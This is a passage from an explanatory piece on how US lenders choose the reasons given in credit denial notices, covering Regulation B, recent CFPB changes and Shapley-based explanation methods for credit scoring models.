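A lender in the United States that turns down a loan application has to send the applicant one short list of reasons. If its explanation methods disagree, the lender must settle on one explanation, whereas a researcher can publish all the results. The lender's model is a scoring model, not a language model, and it uses figures from a person's credit record to estimate the probability that the person will default.

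### The duty to give reasons

A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the "principal reasons" or say that the applicant has a right to ask for them. This duty dates from the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B.

The CFPB's official interpretation of this duty, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system must disclose every factor that was a principal reason, even if its link with creditworthiness is unclear, as with the age of the applicant's car. Shanklin and colleagues read this as a legal requirement of faithfulness, since giving a sensible-sounding reason that the model did not use would break the rule.

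Lenders can include very little in the notice. The CFPB does not require a specific number of reasons, but considers more than four unlikely to help. Lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so they can write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. As with a list of highlighted words, the reader cannot tell exactly what is being claimed about the model.

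Lenders can also choose how to select the reasons. The CFPB describes two acceptable methods, and allows any other that gives substantially similar results to either. Both look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below an average. One method uses the average for applicants who only just passed, and the other uses the average for all applicants. The two can produce different reasons even for a scorecard that simply adds up points, as in this invented case:

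| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 10 | 30 | 20 | 32 | 22 |
| Utilisation (share of available credit in use) | 15 | 25 | 10 | 40 | 25 |
| Late payments | 20 | 35 | 15 | 38 | 18 |

A lender that gives two reasons would list credit history and late payments under the first method, and utilisation and credit history under the second. Both lists are acceptable.

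### The rules in 2026

The CFPB confirmed in a 2022 circular that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give accurate reasons in their credit denial notices. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), it told lenders not to pick reasons from its sample form if those did not accurately identify the real reasons for the denial.

The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it gave general grounds, such as reducing the cost of compliance, and described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The circulars had only explained existing law, so lenders still have a duty to give accurate reasons. But they may have less to fear from breaking it, because the bureau announced in the same notice that it was reducing its enforcement to what statutes require.

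In April 2026 the bureau changed Regulation B itself. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the new rule removed the "effects test", which could make a lending policy unlawful because of its effect on a protected group, whatever the lender intended. Shanklin and colleagues note that the rule kept the notice requirement and the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic.

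The rule took effect on July 21, 2026. Four organisations had already challenged it in a federal court in Washington, where written arguments will continue until January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two more organisations filed a second lawsuit in Massachusetts on October 29. Lenders will owe applicants accurate reasons whichever side wins, because the rule did not change the notice requirement.

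### Dividing the gap between two applicants

Six researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to find the reasons. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, compare the declined applicant $x^D$ with a reference $x^A$, a profile that the lender would approve. They express the estimated probability of default as log-odds, $f$, and divide the gap between the two among the factors:

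$$f(x^D) - f(x^A) = \sum_k E_k$$

Each share $E_k$ is factor $k$'s Shapley value, with the reference profile as the baseline. The lender names the factors with the largest shares. Wells Fargo later applied for a patent on the procedure.

Nair and colleagues demonstrated it on a neural network trained with simulated records of credit-card customers. The lender in their example declines anyone whose probability of default is above 25%. One declined applicant had a probability of 29.4%, and the reference had 1.6%. The age of the applicant's oldest credit account took 59.5% of the gap, and the number of credit inquiries in the past year took 31.2%. (Lenders make an inquiry when they request someone's credit record.)

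Some of the ten predictors measured almost the same thing, and the researchers recommend treating these as one factor. Otherwise the calculation mixes values from the two profiles into combinations that hardly occur in real records, where the model is unreliable. Grouping can also change the reasons. For a second applicant, the largest separate shares were 31.3% for overdue accounts in the past year, 28.9% for the amount overdue and 26.5% for credit age. A two-reason notice would have described late payment twice and omitted credit age. When the researchers grouped the three measures of late payment, the group took 75.7% and credit age came second with 30.2%. (The shares of some other factors were negative.)

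The lender has to calculate a group's share directly, not by adding up the shares of the measures in it. The individual shares of the three late-payment measures added up to 4.546 in log-odds, but their share as a group was 4.476. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) warns about this difference, and adds that the lender cannot tell what to write from a group's share. If the group covers credit cards, the problem could be high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit.

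The distant reference in the demonstration causes a larger problem. In log-odds, the first applicant is at −0.88, the approval line is at −1.10 and the reference is at −4.12. Reaching approval would take only about 7% of the distance from the applicant to the reference. The rest separates a borderline customer from an excellent one. The applicant's three recent inquiries had a total share of 1.01, and the model's response to inquiries is almost linear, so each added roughly 0.34. Approval required a drop of only 0.22, so one fewer inquiry might have been enough, yet the notice would list credit age first.

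### A penalty that depends on two factors

Shapley values were unnecessary for the scorecard, where each factor adds its own points. They matter when factors interact, and Shanklin and colleagues use an invented applicant to show what can go wrong in that case. A short credit history and high utilisation together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither raises them alone. Delinquency (missed payments) adds 3 by itself, and inquiries add 2.5. The reference has none of these problems.

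The Shapley calculation splits the joint penalty equally, so credit history and utilisation get 2 each, and a two-reason notice lists delinquency and inquiries instead. But correcting either credit history or utilisation would remove the whole penalty of 4, more than the applicant would gain by correcting either listed factor alone. If the lender had declined the application by a margin of 3.5, correcting credit history or utilisation would have reversed the decision, but correcting just one of the listed factors would not. If the utilisation figure was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

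Occlusion, an obvious alternative, here ranks factors by the effect of correcting each one alone. But when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, occlusion gives both a score of zero, as it did for "superb" and "wonderful". The table compares the two situations, with a penalty of 4 in both.

| Factor | Shapley share in both situations | Fall if corrected alone, when the penalty needs both factors | Fall if corrected alone, when either factor is enough |
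|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The Shapley shares are the same in both situations, so the applicant would get the same notice whether correcting utilisation removes the whole penalty or none of it.

Ranking reasons by single corrections can also lead to poor advice when the penalty requires both factors. This ranking puts credit history and utilisation at the top, but correcting both lowers the log-odds by only 4, since the first correction already removes the penalty. Correcting delinquency and inquiries lowers them by 5.5, and correcting utilisation and delinquency lowers them by 7. A notice that lists delinquency with either utilisation or credit history would therefore score highest on comprehensiveness. The Shapley notice would score highest on sufficiency, because delinquency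 and inquiries raise the log-odds by more on their own than any other pair does.

### What the purposes of a notice settle

Shanklin and colleagues look to the purposes of the law to decide how to choose the reasons. Congress wanted to discourage discrimination by making lenders state the basis of their decisions. It also wanted applicants to learn where they fell short, so they could improve their position or correct errors.

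These purposes support a reference near the approval line. The notice has to explain why the lender declined the application instead of approving it, and applicants who want to qualify need to know how they differ from people who barely did. One of the CFPB's two example methods makes this comparison. Nair and colleagues also allow such a reference and list the nearest point on the approval line as an option, but their demonstration used a much stronger profile.

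The case for a nearby reference is persuasive, but the law does not require one, because the CFPB's other example compares the applicant with everyone who applied. Nair and colleagues also point out that the position of the line is itself an estimate, and that a lender may struggle to justify using a different reference for each customer. They warn that scores from models built from decision trees move in steps, so two nearly identical applicants on opposite sides of a step can have very different scores. No explanation of the gap will seem reasonable to the applicant the lender declined.

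A reference's distance from the line also doesn't determine which factors it shares with the applicant. In the example where the penalty applies only when a short credit history and high utilisation occur together, a profile whose only problem is a short history gets the same score as a spotless one. If the lender uses that profile as the reference, utilisation is assigned the full penalty of 4, and the notice lists utilisation and delinquency. If the reference has high utilisation instead, the notice lists credit history and delinquency. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* averages the shares over several approved applicants, which makes the result less dependent on any one of them, but the lender still has to decide how much weight to give each.

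The purposes do not determine how to treat joint effects. Splitting the penalty avoids counting it twice, which makes sense if the principal reasons are the factors with the largest shares of responsibility for the gap. But a notice that omits utilisation does little to help an applicant who could have qualified by reducing it. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender who uses Shapley shares must justify doing so, but they offer no alternative rule. Giving four reasons would remove the conflict in this example because the notice would include every factor, but real models often have more factors than a useful notice can hold.

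A faithfulness metric cannot settle how the lender should choose its reasons either. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote the Wells Fargo procedure in their three-part form, which gave them a metric that correlates the fall in the score with the share of the listed factors that the lender has replaced. Among notices of the same length, the one with the largest Shapley shares always ranks best on this metric. A lender could therefore report a perfect result without showing that Shapley shares are the right way to choose reasons.

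### The lender's freedom to choose

The lender that makes these choices also made the decision the applicant may want to dispute. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) examine such situations, where the provider and recipient of an explanation have opposing interests. They argue that no single correct explanation exists, even when everything about the model is known. The provider can therefore choose an accurate model and still produce explanations that neither the recipient nor an examiner can successfully contest, without designing the model to deceive a particular explanation method.

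The invented applicant shows how much freedom a lender could have. When the penalty needs both factors, there are six possible pairs of reasons, and the lender can defend four of them:

- Delinquency and inquiries have the largest Shapley shares against a spotless reference.
- Utilisation and delinquency have the largest shares against a reference with a short credit history.
- Credit history and delinquency have the largest shares against a reference with high utilisation.
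- Credit history and utilisation have the largest effects when corrected alone.

A lender that did not want questions about utilisation could use the spotless reference and leave utilisation off the list of reasons, without stating anything false about the model. The applicant would see only the list. Bordt and colleagues show that a provider can exploit this kind of ambiguity, but not that lenders do.

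An examiner with access to the model could recalculate the reasons using other references and see which factors drop off the list. Regulators could also require lenders to set the reference, the grouping of factors and the treatment of joint effects before they receive any applications. This would stop lenders from choosing the most convenient reasons case by case, but they could still adopt a rule that tends to keep an awkward factor off the list.
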